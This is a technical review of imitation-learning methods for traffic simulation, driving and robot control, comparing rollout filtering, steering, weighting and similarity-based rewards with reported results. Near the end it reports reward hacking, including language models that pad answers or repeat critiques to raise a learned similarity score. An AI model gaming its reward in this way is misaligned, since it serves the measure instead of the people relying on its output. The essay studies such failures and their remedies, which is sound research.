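The policy controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian in a recorded traffic scene. It receives one second of the recording and then simulates the next eight. Every half-second it gives a probability to each of 2,048 possible movements, so each road user makes 16 choices per rollout. Let $V$ be the set of movements, $f(s,a)$ the state that movement $a$ leads to from state $s$, and $\hat s_{t+1}$ the next state in the log. CAT-K executes

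$$a_t=\arg\min_{a\in \text{top-}K(s_t)} d\big(f(s_t,a),\,\hat s_{t+1}\big)$$

where top-$K$ contains the $K$ movements with the highest probability under the policy, and $d$ is the average gap between the four corners of the simulated road user's bounding box and those of the logged one. The training target is a different movement:

$$\hat a_t=\arg\min_{a\in V} d\big(f(s_t,a),\,\hat s_{t+1}\big)$$

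CAT-K executes only movements that are already likely under the policy, but the target can be any movement in the vocabulary. Suppose a car is 30 centimetres to the left of its logged position, and its three most likely movements would leave it 35, 25 and 40 centimetres off. With $K=3$, CAT-K executes the second. Another movement, to which the policy assigns a low probability, would leave the car only 5 centimetres off, and this becomes the label for the current state. The next step starts 25 centimetres off and gets its own label. The policy therefore receives examples of recovery, as ALVINN did from its shifted images, but from states reached by executing the policy's own likely movements.

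With $K=1$, the car always makes the most likely movement, so there is no steering. With $K=2{,}048$, the executed movement is the same as the target, the rollout follows the log as closely as the vocabulary allows, and the method reduces to behaviour cloning. Between these values, increasing $K$ shifts the rollout from states the learner would reach on its own towards the demonstrated ones.

The rollout has to stay near the log because the training target makes no sense elsewhere. If the human turned left at a junction and the simulated car drives straight on, driving straight isn't a mistake. But the target is the movement that lands closest to the log, which would now make the car veer towards the side street. CAT-K takes its targets from an older method, Data as Demonstrator, which fails in this way when rollouts diverge. In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) dispute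 that rollouts must stay close and train on unguided ones. Steering also fails if the left turn isn't among the $K$ most likely movements, so Zhang and colleagues train the policy by behaviour cloning first and use CAT-K only for fine-tuning.

### Filtering left the policy worse than before

For the comparison, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one cloned policy in different ways for five epochs (passes through the training data) and tested them on 880 scenes. They scored *realism* by comparing 32 simulated rollouts per scene with what the real road users did. The realism score combines scores for movement (speeds and accelerations), interaction (such as collisions) and map (such as leaving the road). Higher is better for every score.

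| Fine-tuning | Realism | Movement | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 | 0.4512 | 0.8076 | 0.8697 |
| More behaviour cloning | 0.7590 | 0.4514 | 0.8096 | 0.8700 |
| Top-5 rollouts, unfiltered | 0.6478 | 0.3313 | 0.6847 | 0.7528 |
| Top-5 rollouts with a distance filter | 0.6860 | 0.3356 | 0.7466 | 0.8083 |
| Top-5 with distance-based sampling | 0.7058 | 0.3536 | 0.7579 | 0.8400 |
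| CAT-5 | 0.7423 | 0.4251 | 0.7917 | 0.8601 |
| CAT-32 | 0.7616 | 0.4583 | 0.8105 | 0.8720 |

In the unfiltered top-5 rollouts, each road user made one of its five most likely movements, sampled according to the policy's probabilities. The filter then removed rollouts that had strayed too far from the log. Distance-based sampling, a loose form of steering, draws from the same five movements but favours those that end closer to the log.

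Training on unfiltered rollouts lowered realism by 0.110, and the filter recovered about a third of that. The filtered policy was still much worse than the one with no fine-tuning. Drawing from more movements helped only a little, with the filtered policy scoring 0.6904 with 16 movements, 0.6950 with 32 and 0.6979 with 64. The published results contain one filtered run for each of these settings and no sweep over thresholds. A better threshold might have done somewhat better, but it would have needed to add at least 0.06 to match the policy without fine-tuning.

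Steering does not always improve the policy either. CAT-5 chose from the same number of movements as the filtered rollouts and did far better, but it too ended up below the starting policy. CAT-K improved on the starting policy only when $K$ was 16 or more, and its scores varied little from there, between 0.7602 and 0.7617 for $K$ from 16 to 64. The best of these is less than 0.003 above the result of more behaviour cloning. The comparison is therefore better evidence that filtering can do harm than that steering helps much.

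The exact selection rule may not matter much. One variant reversed CAT-K's order by taking the five movements that landed closest to the log, then drawing among them by the policy's probabilities. It scored 0.7596. Drawing from the five closest movements without using the policy's probabilities scored between 0.7554 and 0.7562, slightly worse than no fine-tuning. Staying near the log at every step seems to prevent most of the damage, and using the probabilities adds a small gain.

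### Wasted rollouts and thresholds that don't transfer

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons against filtering rollouts after they are collected. The first is that filtering wastes data. If each of a car's 16 choices has a 90% chance of remaining compatible with the log, only $0.9^{16}$, or 19%, of the rollouts stay compatible to the end. A filter on whole rollouts discards the other 81%, including all the good steps before the first departure. Steering keeps every rollout, as long as at least one of the $K$ most likely movements is compatible at each step.

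The second reason is that no single distance threshold suits every scene. A car that drives 3% slower than its log at 30 metres per second is about 7 metres behind after eight seconds, which is harmless on an empty motorway. In a car park, one metre to the side can mean a collision. A threshold of 2 metres would reject the motorway rollout and accept the one in the car park. Engineers could set thresholds by speed, but the distance to other road users matters as well. $K$, by contrast, is a rank and has no unit. The likely movements of a slow car presumably differ by centimetres and those of a fast car by much more, so the same $K$ lets the fast car deviate further.

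These reasons explain why filtering is inefficient and awkward to tune, but waste alone would only slow learning, not make a policy worse than it was at the start. The damage may have come from the targets, because the filter recovered about half of the loss in the interaction and map scores but only 4% of the loss in the movement score. Suppose a car is slow to leave a traffic light and falls 3 metres behind its log. The target is the movement that lands closest to the log, which makes up all 3 metres in half a second, so the car has to go 6 metres per second faster than the real one did. A filter with a 4-metre threshold keeps this rollout, and the policy learns to lurch. Steering keeps the gaps smaller and the corrections gentler. Zhang and colleagues say that large deviations invalidate the targets, but the link to the movement score is an inference from their numbers.

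### A filter that worked for a single car

Filtering did much better in a second experiment, where the policy controlled only one car and chose among 16 predicted movements per step instead of 2,048 fixed ones.

| Fine-tuning | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.68% | 0.53% |
| Top-3 rollouts, unfiltered | 4.15% | 1.40% |
| Top-3 rollouts with a distance filter | 4.09% | 0.76% |
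| CAT-3 | 4.22% | 0.35% |
| CAT-8 | 7.71% | 0.45% |

The filtered policy collided least, though CAT-3 left the road less than half as often. Both differences are small in absolute terms. If the test again covered 880 scenes, the filtered policy had about 36 collisions and left the road about 7 times, while CAT-3 had about 37 collisions and left the road about 3 times. Both collided clearly less often than the starting policy, which had about 50 collisions.

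Zhang and colleagues explain that filtering is adequate when the demonstrations are well behaved and not very diverse, as with a single car. If most human drivers would do the same thing, few rollouts take another branch, so the filter discards fewer of them and the log remains a sensible target. In their traffic scenes, however, pedestrians and cyclists may break the rules, and the log records only one of many possible outcomes.

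The experiment also qualifies the claim that $K$ is easy to set. CAT-8 collided more often than the policy without fine-tuning. The best values of $K$ were 2 or 3 in this experiment and 32 to 40 in the traffic experiment, so $K$ has to be chosen to suit the number and variety of the policy's actions, even if it doesn't have to be tuned for each scene.

### RoaD extends steering to cars that drive from camera images

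CAT-K needs a list of actions to rank and a way to compute which action leads back to the log. An end-to-end driving policy, which turns camera images into a planned path, has neither, because its plans are continuous and a separate controller follows them with delays and noise. Such policies also tend to produce similar plans each time, so there may be no plan near the log to choose. And because every step requires new camera images, collecting fresh rollouts throughout training is impractical.

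Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025), in *RoaD*, a project led by the chip company NVIDIA, replaced the ranked list with random samples. At each step the policy generates 64 candidate plans, and the car follows the one closest to the log over the next two seconds. If even that plan is more than 3 metres away on average, a *recovery mode* blends it with the log. Let $p_k$ be the planned position $k$ tenths of a second ahead and $\hat p_k$ the logged one. The car then follows

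$$p'_k=(1-\lambda_k)\,p_k+\lambda_k\,\hat p_k,\qquad \lambda_k=\min(1,\;k/30)$$

If the plan runs parallel to the log at a distance of 4 metres, the blended path is 2 metres from the log after 1.5 seconds and joins it after 3 seconds.

RoaD ("rollouts as demonstrations") then trains the policy by behaviour cloning on these rollouts. The policy learns to produce the plans that the car followed, so RoaD doesn't need a separate recovery target. Since these plans mostly come from the policy itself, training on them would teach it little without the selection and blending steps, which bring in the information about the human's driving.

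The policy had already learned from 20,000 hours of human driving in 25 countries. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues collected three rollouts in each of 8,251 scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives in 3D and renders camera views from new positions. They tested on 920 other scenes. The driving score is the average number of kilometres between incidents, which are collisions or departures from the marked lanes.

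| Training | Driving score | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.444 | 5.3% | 28.3% |
| Human drives, re-rendered in the simulator | 0.499 | 4.6% | 25.8% |
| RoaD without guidance | 0.485 | 5.8% | 25.4% |
| RoaD without recovery mode | 0.503 | 5.2% | 24.9% |
| RoaD | 0.630 | 2.4% | 21.0% |

The row for re-rendered human drives is the most useful baseline, because those drives familiarise the policy with the simulator's images without showing it any drifted states. RoaD scores 0.13 above this baseline and 0.19 above the base policy. Without the recovery mode, RoaD does no better than this baseline, so choosing among 64 samples was not enough by itself, probably because the samples were too alike. With the recovery mode, choosing among more samples helped, raising the full method's score from 0.579 with 16 samples to 0.640 with 128.

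These results show that steering helps a camera-based policy if the steering is strong enough to keep the policy near the log. None of the variants discarded distant rollouts, so the results don't repeat the comparison in the traffic experiment.

Collecting the rollouts once was nearly as good as collecting them continually. In traffic simulation, where it was practical for Garcia-Cobo and colleagues to test this, realism rose from 0.7653 to 0.7664 with one collection and to 0.7673 with continual collection. In the driving experiment, a second round of collection and training raised the driving score from 0.630 to 0.661, but the collision rate also rose, from 2.4% to 4.2%. The score rose despite the extra collisions because the policy left the road less often and drove further.

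### What RoaD's driving scores leave out

All of RoaD's results come from simulation, and the other traffic replays its recorded movements without reacting to the car. According to the supplement to *RoaD*, the evaluation excludes anything that happens when the car is more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the reconstructed images get worse with distance from it. This exclusion may well favour the base policy, which presumably strays more often. But it also means that the scores don't measure how a policy trained to stay near the recorded path behaves once it is far away.

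Garcia-Cobo and colleagues tested whether the RoaD-trained policy had just adapted to the simulator's visual flaws by moving it to scenes reconstructed with a different technique. On 75 scenes chosen for dense traffic, its driving score fell from 0.75 to 0.58, while the base policy's rose from 0.28 to 0.33. A policy trained on re-rendered human drives scored 0.42 in the original reconstructions and 0.35 in the new ones, hardly better than the base policy. RoaD therefore kept most of its advantage, although the uncertainty is large (the 0.75 has a standard deviation of 0.23) and both tests were in simulation, not on real roads.

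The method also needs a good starting policy and a log that remains a sensible guide after small deviations. Blending the plan with the log can break the second condition. If the plan passes a parked car on the left and the log passes it on the right, a path halfway between them hits the car. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with RoaD, describes recovery targets built this way as often poor or unsafe.

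Da Col and colleagues tested the recovery mode on two smaller camera-based models, TransFuser and VaVAM, which each produce a single fixed plan rather than several samples to choose from. The score is a percentage that rises with progress along the route and is zero for any scene in which the car causes a collision, leaves the road or moves more than 4 metres from the log. The recovery mode raised TransFuser's score from 26.5 to 32.9, whereas behaviour cloning on re-rendered drives lowered it to 12.8. VaVAM's score rose from 3.9 to 30.7 with the recovery mode, but cloning alone brought it to 25.2, so most of the gain came from adapting to the simulator. The remaining 5.5 points are uncertain because the result with the recovery mode varied by about 4 points between training runs. A method that lets the model drift and takes the correct plan from a separately trained teacher scored higher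 on both models, with 41.8 for TransFuser and 37.1 for VaVAM.

### Leaderboard scores on two scales

CAT-K and RoaD both appear on the leaderboard of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for traffic simulators, but the scores in the two papers are not comparable because the scoring changed in between. Zhang and colleagues report 0.7702 for CAT-K, while Garcia-Cobo and colleagues list the same method at 0.7846. According to Waymo's *sim agents* page, the 2025 metrics include traffic-light violations and a new filter on which vehicles count towards the time-to-collision measure.

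The change in scoring rules can mislead readers even within one table. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues list RoaD at 0.7847 and the model it started from, SMART-tiny, at 0.7591, but the SMART-tiny score uses the 2024 rules. The apparent gain of 0.026 comes mostly from the change in rules. Under the 2025 rules, Hwang, Om and colleagues (2026) report in *Flow-ERD* 0.7814 for SMART, 0.7846 for CAT-K and 0.7847 for RoaD. Both steering methods therefore gain about 0.003 and score almost the same. Several newer methods rank above both, including Flow-ERD at 0.7878, which trains on the simulator's own rollouts to match the overall distribution of recorded behaviour instead of a single log.

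Hwang and colleagues also found that steering made rollouts less diverse. They simulated each scene several times and measured diversity as the average distance between the resulting rollouts. It was 0.1655 for SMART, 0.1491 after CAT-K (10% lower) and 0.1585 after RoaD (4% lower). This is a drawback in a simulator meant to expose a self-driving car to many possible situations. However, some of the lost diversity may have been drift, because errors and rare but sensible manoeuvres both increase the measure.

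Hwang and colleagues may report another case of successful filtering. They describe RoaD as sampling many rollouts and keeping those close to the log, whereas Garcia-Cobo and colleagues select a plan at every step. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned their own simulator with RoaD, its realism rose from 0.7836 to 0.7856. If they implemented RoaD as they describe it, discarding whole rollouts improved a traffic policy after all. The policy would have been trained on the movements in the retained rollouts rather than on corrections towards the log, so the lurching problem would not have arisen. This is a guess, because their description of RoaD is only a clause long.

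### Discarding states that a learned model simulated

A filter has a clearer role when the rollouts come from an unreliable simulator. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), a reinforcement-learning method by Janner and co-workers, reduces the real experience an agent needs by learning a model that predicts the next state. It starts from states the agent really visited and uses the model to simulate further steps as extra training data. The model's errors accumulate along a simulated rollout just as a policy's do, so MBPO usually simulates only one step at a time. *When to Trust Your Data* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the problem on a pendulum task, where MBPO needed more real experience when it simulated ten steps at a time than when it simulated one.

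Their remedy is to simulate longer rollouts and discard the simulated states that lie far from all real ones. A simulated state $\hat s$ stays in the training data only if

$$\min_{s\in D_{\text{real}}}\lVert \hat s-s\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

where $D_{\text{real}}$ holds the states the agent has visited. The filter removes single states, so a rollout that leaves the familiar region and comes back loses only its middle. The reference data are the agent's own experience, including its failures, and not an expert's demonstrations. Closeness therefore indicates that the model's prediction is probably accurate, and carries no information about whether the behaviour is good.

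Li and colleagues support this with a bound. Let $L$ be an upper limit on how quickly the model's predicted next state changes with its inputs. If a simulated state and action lie within $\varepsilon$ of a real pair, the two next states differ by at most $L\varepsilon$, plus terms for randomness and the model's estimation error. With $L=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the simulated step ends within 0.2 of the real one, ignoring those terms. A second bound shows that the two steps then produce similar updates to the agent's value estimates. The guarantee loosens as $\varepsilon$ grows, but it doesn't determine which $\varepsilon$ is best.

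The threshold problem returns here, but Li and colleagues avoided it in two of their three tasks by using ranks, as CAT-K does. They sorted the simulated states by distance and discarded a percentage of them, starting with the most distant. At the start of training they discarded everything beyond the first simulated step. They then lowered the percentage steadily to zero, because the model improves as real experience accumulates. They used a fixed threshold only for HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner.

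The filtered agents needed fewer real interactions than MBPO on all three tasks and finished with higher rewards on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, even though they used one learned model and MBPO used seven. The pendulum result averages ten runs, but the other two tasks had only one run each, which is weak evidence because results in this field vary widely between random seeds. The filtered agents also simulated two to ten steps at a time, while MBPO simulated one. No unfiltered agent with equally long rollouts was tested on HalfCheetah or Walker2d, so we can't separate the effect of the filter from that of the longer rollouts.

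Discarding may still work better here than in traffic simulation. Simulated steps from a small learned model take little compute, so waste matters less. A distant state in MBPO may also be a product of the model's errors that the agent could never reach, and training on it would teach the agent about situations that don't occur. In traffic simulation, a car that drifts 3 metres from its log is usually still in a position that a real car could reach, and only the label is wrong.

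## Can similarity serve as a weight or a reward instead of a test?

A filter with a 4-metre limit keeps a rollout that strays 3.9 metres from its log and discards one that strays 4.1 metres, although the two are nearly the same. A graded signal avoids this abrupt cutoff and allows every rollout to be used. Similarity can act as a weight, which sets how strongly the policy copies each recorded action, or as a reward, which the policy learns to increase by trial and error.

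The drawback is that training then optimises the similarity measure, most directly when the measure is a reward. If the measure wrongly scores stalled runs highly, using it as a reward encourages the learner to stall, whereas using it as a filter does harm only as often as stalls happen to occur.

### How RAIL weights its data

RAIL (May 2026), the weighting method that Yoon and Seo present in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, clones a small expert set together with a large supplementary set of unknown quality. Each state-action pair counts in the cloning loss according to its discriminator score $d(s,a)$:

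$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\omega(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)\right],\qquad \omega(s,a)=\frac{d(s,a)}{1-d(s,a)}$$

Suppose the data contain three different actions for the same state, with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their weights are 0.25, 1 and 9. A policy that chooses among discrete actions minimizes the loss by picking each action in proportion to its weight, so it picks these three 2%, 10% and 88% of the time. A filter that accepted scores of 0.5 and above would drop the first action and weight the other two equally.

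The formula comes from statistics. If $p_E$ and $p_S$ are the densities of a pair in the expert and supplementary data, a perfect discriminator outputs $p_E/(p_E+p_S)$, and the weight becomes $p_E/p_S$. Weighting by this ratio makes the supplementary data resemble the expert data on average. That is an odd goal for data meant to cover states the expert never visits, because $p_E$ is zero there and the ideal weight is zero for good and bad actions alike. RAIL presumably learns something in those states because a real discriminator's scores change gradually from familiar to unfamiliar states. Yoon and Seo also clip the scores to between 0.01 and 0.99, so every pair has a weight of at least 0.01.

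A low weight doesn't cancel a bad example, either. If the only recorded action in a state is wrong, a flexible enough policy will learn it whatever its weight, because the data has no other action to learn there.

Discriminators are also hard to train when expert data are scarce. With 10,000 expert pairs and a million supplementary ones, a pair equally typical of both sets should score 0.5, but a discriminator that counts every pair equally gives it about 0.01. Clipping at a minimum of 0.01 then gives the same weight to every pair less typical of the expert than this one. Without clipping, dividing all the weights by 100 would be harmless, since mostly their relative size matters. Yoon and Seo found that the discriminator's training was slower and less stable with few expert samples. They added a penalty that pulls $d$ towards a rough estimate of $p_E/(p_E+p_S)$ and weakens during training.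 Adding it to an earlier weighting method raised the scores of four simulated robots by 3 to 6 points, with 10,000 expert samples.

### Varied data did most of the work

Yoon and Seo tested the policies by adding random noise to the robot's state. Without noise, RAIL and three competing methods scored within about two points of one another on every task. The table shows scores at the highest noise level, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. CCIL generates extra training data with a learned model of the system.

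| Robot | Behaviour cloning | CCIL | RAIL, near-expert supplementary data only | RAIL, all supplementary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10.5 | 53.7 | 12.6 | 62.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 6.0 | 42.4 | 5.9 | 49.6 |
| Walker2d | 1.3 | 22.7 | 11.3 | 48.6 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5.6 | 21.8 | 3.3 | 38.7 |

RAIL was the most robust method, but only with varied data. When the supplementary runs came from a mixture of medium and expert policies, it did little better than plain cloning, and slightly worse on two robots. Even runs by random policies helped, raising the HalfCheetah score from 33.6 to 49.6 when added to the rest. This supports keeping poor rollouts, but it is weaker evidence about the weights, because none of the methods compared clones the whole mixture without weights.

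### Copying one's own experience

The same weights let RAIL keep learning after deployment by treating the robot's own experience as another set of demonstrations of unknown quality. RAIL updates the policy only when it detects a shift. It fits a density to the states in each data set, and if the average of the two densities stays below 0.4 for 20 steps, it retrains the discriminator and the policy on the experience collected during that time. The threshold came from a grid search, and since a density depends on the units of the state, 0.4 wouldn't carry over to another robot.

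Yoon and Seo started several methods from the same trained policy and let them adapt to the noise. Plain cloning got worse because it copied the policy's mistakes with full weight. RAIL improved most. A version of RAIL without the shift detector, which learned from all its experience, improved less. The detector also cut training time by about 54%. On three robots, RAIL's returns fluctuated less from episode to episode than those of GAIL, an older reward-based method, but on Ant they fluctuated more.

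Weighted cloning can only raise or lower the weight on actions that the robot has already taken, so it can't teach the right recovery if the robot has never performed it. With a reward, the learner can search for actions that nobody has recorded.

### Rewards from a discriminator

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, turns a discriminator's score into a reward. The discriminator learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, while the learner, as Santana puts it, tries to fool the discriminator. Training alternates between the two, so the reward changes as the learner improves. A later variant, AIRL, uses the logarithm of RAIL's weight as its reward.

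| Score $d$ | RAIL weight $d/(1-d)$ | GAIL reward $-\ln(1-d)$ | AIRL reward $\ln d-\ln(1-d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.22 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

The sign of the reward matters as much as the ranking. GAIL's reward in this form is always positive, so every extra step adds to the agent's total. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) illustrates this using an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of $R$ for an expert action and zero otherwise. Suppose the expert finishes in 100 steps and earns $100R$. If later rewards count as much as early ones, an agent that copies the first 99 steps and then alternates between an expert action and a wrong one until step 1,000 earns about $550R$ without ever finishing the task.

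AIRL's reward can instead lead agents to end episodes early, as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative, and the agent avoids them by ending the episode. The same paper points out that a positive reward can make GAIL look more effective than it is. In tasks where the agent only has to stay upright, almost any positive reward teaches it to do so, even with a poor discriminator.

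A discriminator may learn little about expert play. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), for example, applies GAIL to a tabletop game in which players hit a ball with pegs. Training was stable, and the discriminator's accuracy settled at 55–60%. The learner played badly, even though accuracy that close to chance would normally suggest that it had become hard to distinguish from the expert. Probing the discriminator showed that its score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball. Good players stay near the ball, but that isn't enough to win. The scores also varied little, which made them a weak reward.

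One current line of work improves the initial reward. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) first clones the expert and then uses $\log\pi^{\text{BC}}(a\mid s)$, the log-probability that the cloned policy assigns to an action, as the initial reward.

### Optimal transport as a fixed formula

A reward that changes during training is hard to optimise, because behaviour that earned a high score yesterday may not earn one today. Haldar, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Watch and Match*, replaced the discriminator with optimal transport. Their method, ROT, charges each step of the rollout for its share of the cost of the cheapest transport plan $P^*$:

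$$r_i=-\sum_j c(i,j)\,P^*_{ij}$$

The gripper that overshoots goes 0, 1, 2, 5 where the expert went 0, 1, 2, 3. Its first three steps earn 0 and the last earns −0.5, so the learner can tell which step to change. Filtering whole runs would show only that something was wrong.

ROT starts from a cloned policy and improves it by reinforcement learning with a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward. An untrained critic's predictions are so poor that training on them soon erases what the policy learned by cloning. ROT therefore keeps a cloning term in the loss. The term's weight depends on how often the critic rates the cloned policy's action above the current policy's, so it shrinks as the current policy improves on the cloned one.

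On 14 tasks with a real robot arm, each with one human demonstration and an hour of practice, ROT succeeded in 90.1% of trials, compared with 36.1% for the cloned policy it started from. An adversarial method with the same starting policy and cloning term succeeded in 14.6%, so an hour of practice had made it worse. Haldar and colleagues attribute this result to slow learning at first, so more practice might have reversed it.

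ROT did noticeably worse at putting a peg in a box and at pressing a switch. Haldar and colleagues suspect this is because the camera could hardly show whether the peg was in the box or behind it. A reward for visual similarity can't distinguish success from failure when the two look alike.

### A robot that imitates its most confident runs

T²VLA (June 2026), the method in Chen and colleagues' *Trust Your Instincts*, uses DTW as a reward. It fine-tunes vision-language-action models, robot policies that choose actions from camera images and a written instruction. If $D$ is the DTW distance between two action sequences of lengths $M$ and $T$, their similarity is

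$$\text{Sim}=\frac{1}{1+D/\max(M,T)}$$

An average distance of 0 gives a similarity of 1, 0.1 gives 0.91, and 1 gives 0.5. For one pair of runs with similar shapes but different timing, the similarity was 0.946 with DTW and 0.691 with step-by-step Euclidean distance. Chen and colleagues don't report any policy trained with the Euclidean version, so this example doesn't show that DTW trains better policies.

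The reference trajectories, which the paper calls experts, aren't human demonstrations. They are the policy's own rollouts. For each instruction the policy makes eight attempts, and the one with the highest average log-probability per action becomes the *local expert*. A pool keeps the five most confident local experts so far. Each attempt then earns

$$r=w\,\text{Sim}(\tau,\tau_{\text{local}})+(1-w)\max_{\tau_p\in\text{pool}}\text{Sim}(\tau,\tau_p)$$

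where $w$ rises from 0 to 1 as the local expert's confidence approaches the highest in the pool. (A further term penalises drift from the original policy.) Human demonstrations enter only through the training of that original policy. Nothing in the loop checks whether an attempt succeeded.

The method still works surprisingly well when the policy is already fairly good. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, it raised one model's average success rate from 91.0% to 97.2%, compared with 99.1% for a method that learns from the true outcome. Chen and colleagues also started from policies trained on a single demonstration per task:

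| LIBERO suite | One demonstration | After T²VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 63.6% | 84.0% |
| Object | 54.9% | 74.6% |
| Goal | 59.6% | 83.6% |
| Long (multi-step tasks) | 17.3% | 11.0% |

The gains depend on how well confidence predicts success. In 2,000 rollouts of another model, the runs selected as experts succeeded 96% of the time, compared with about 64% overall. But confidence worked poorly as a reward by itself. On the Long suite, with a well-trained starting policy, rewarding confidence directly raised success from 86.5% to about 90%, after which success fell to 84–85%. Using confidence only to choose references, and DTW to score the other runs, raised success to 95.3%.

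The failure with one demonstration is a case of misplaced confidence. At a success rate of 17.3%, there is a 22% chance that all eight attempts fail if they are independent, and a higher chance if some tasks are much harder than others. When all eight fail, the method still picks an expert from among them. It also rescales rewards within each group of eight, so some of the failures count as better than average and the policy learns to repeat them.

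Chen and colleagues show one such group, in which the most confident run stopped early in the task and runs that got further scored lower. They explain that a weak policy is most confident in the familiar opening states, so runs that never leave those states tend to score higher. Rewarding similarity to such a run teaches the robot to stop early.

A competent policy could have a similar problem if it were confidently wrong about one thing. Suppose a robot is most confident when it reaches for the wrong cup. That run becomes the reference, attempts at the right cup get less reward, and the robot starts the next round even more confident in the wrong choice. Chen and colleagues looked for growing overconfidence and didn't find it. On the Spatial suite, the correlation between confidence and success rose from 0.58 to 0.86 over 200 training steps. But the method works on that suite, and they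 report no such check for the one-demonstration policy that got worse.

### Adding similarity to a task reward

If the programmer can recognise success, similarity needn't carry the whole reward. Fujii and colleagues, in *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (October 2025), train simulated animals that should reach a target and move realistically on the way. The reward at step $t$ is

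$$R_t=R_t^{\text{touch}}-\alpha R_t^{\text{DTW}}$$

where $R^{\text{touch}}$ is 1 when, say, a male newt reaches the female, and $R^{\text{DTW}}$ is the open-ended DTW cost of the run so far. Fujii and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 for silkmoths and artificial pursuers and to 0.5 for flies and newts, whose DTW distances are larger, to keep the two terms comparable in size. With too small an $\alpha$ the animals would head straight for the target, and with too large a one the target would hardly matter.

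Because the DTW cost is cumulative, the formula penalizes the same deviation repeatedly. If an animal is one unit off the recorded path at step 10 of 100 and on it otherwise, the formula can penalize that unit at step 10 and at every later step, about 91 times in all. The penalty is also never positive, so an animal can reduce it by finishing sooner. The artificial pursuers took much shorter paths than the recorded ones, but so did those trained with a rival method that has no such penalty.

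That rival method uses DTW to decide which of the expert's actions the agent should copy at each step. On flies, it came closer to the recordings than the DTW reward did, even as measured by DTW distance. Its median improvement over behaviour cloning was 9.3, compared with 8.0 for the DTW reward with pre-training and 6.8 without. On newts, the DTW reward without pre-training matched the recorded durations better, but the DTW distances didn't differ reliably. On silkmoths, the methods didn't differ reliably. Fujii and colleagues suggest that copying actions suits short movements and small data sets (they had 107 fly episodes), while a reward for the whole path suits animals that pause and zigzag.

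### What learners do to raise the score

The errors that a similarity measure misses become more serious once a learner earns reward by exploiting them. Huey and colleagues give an example in which a robot stuck at the second stage of a task earns the same DTW reward as one that completes it. The robot loses no reward while it waits there and is penalized only for the last few steps.

Huey and colleagues trained simulated robot arms on ten tasks, using one video per task with its last four-fifths sped up by a factor of five to ten. On average, the arms earned 1% of the expert's return with the DTW reward, 4% with optimal transport, and 50% with the team's own reward, which is based on ordered coverage. Tang and co-workers' assembly robots did far better with DTW, but their reward compared hand positions over the last ten steps, while Huey and colleagues compared image features over whole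 videos with distorted timing.

Ordered coverage never falls, so a robot could reach the goal once, leave, and keep collecting reward. The reward prevents this by multiplying the coverage of all the earlier stages by the robot's current closeness to the last one. Policies could still skip a stage. In one task, the arm should pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. The arm starts near the stick, which already earns partial credit for the early stages, and some policies went straight to the bottle and pushed it without the stick. Training first with a reward that makes the robot spend equal time on each stage led to policies that picked up the stick.

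Language models also exploit gaps in similarity rewards. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model is trained to write critiques that resemble human ones. When the score was the share of the human's points that the model also made, the model wrote far too many critiques. A score that also penalised superfluous points worked for longer, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques and its judgements became less accurate.

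The clearest measurement of this pressure is in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026). They fine-tuned a small language model on 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, a stronger model that served as the expert. They trained a discriminator on eight features of an answer, including its length, and used $\log d$ as the reward for further training. With the discriminator frozen, average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, though the expert's answers averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator usually rated the model's answers as more expert-like than the expert's own, ranking a random expert answer above a random model answer only 7.6% of the time.

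The model had also become worse. Before training on the frozen reward, another language model acting as judge preferred the fine-tuned model to the original in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Afterward, the figure was 58.1%. Retraining the discriminator on the model's latest answers, as GAIL does, kept the length near 648 tokens and raised the figure to 85.8%. Haldar and colleagues wanted to avoid changing rewards because they cause instability, but here the changing reward stopped the exploitation. Wiliński and colleagues got nearly the same result by removing length from the features, with 83.7% for a frozen discriminator and 84.6% for a retrained one. This remedy is simpler, but it requires someone to identify the feature that the learner is exploiting.

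## What does a learner lose when its drifted rollouts are thrown away?

Weighting rollouts or adjusting their rewards keeps drifted rollouts in training, while filtering removes them. The policy then learns only from rollouts that passed the filter, but once deployed it must act in any state it reaches. This selection effect limits how much filtering can help.

Suppose a policy makes 100 runs. In 60 of them, it stays close to the demonstrations and succeeds. In the other 40, it drifts, and 30 of those runs fail.

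| Further training | Runs that drift | Share of these that fail | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| On filtered rollouts | 30 | 75% | 22.5 |
| On recoveries | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| On both | 30 | 25% | 7.5 |

Filtering makes this policy steadier, so only 30 runs drift, but the accepted rollouts contain no recoveries and three-quarters of the drifting runs still fail. Recovery training doesn't prevent drift, but it leaves fewer than half as many failures. Filtering would have to cut the number of drifting runs to about 13 to do as well. If recovery from drift were impossible, however, recovery training would be useless and only preventing drift would reduce failures.

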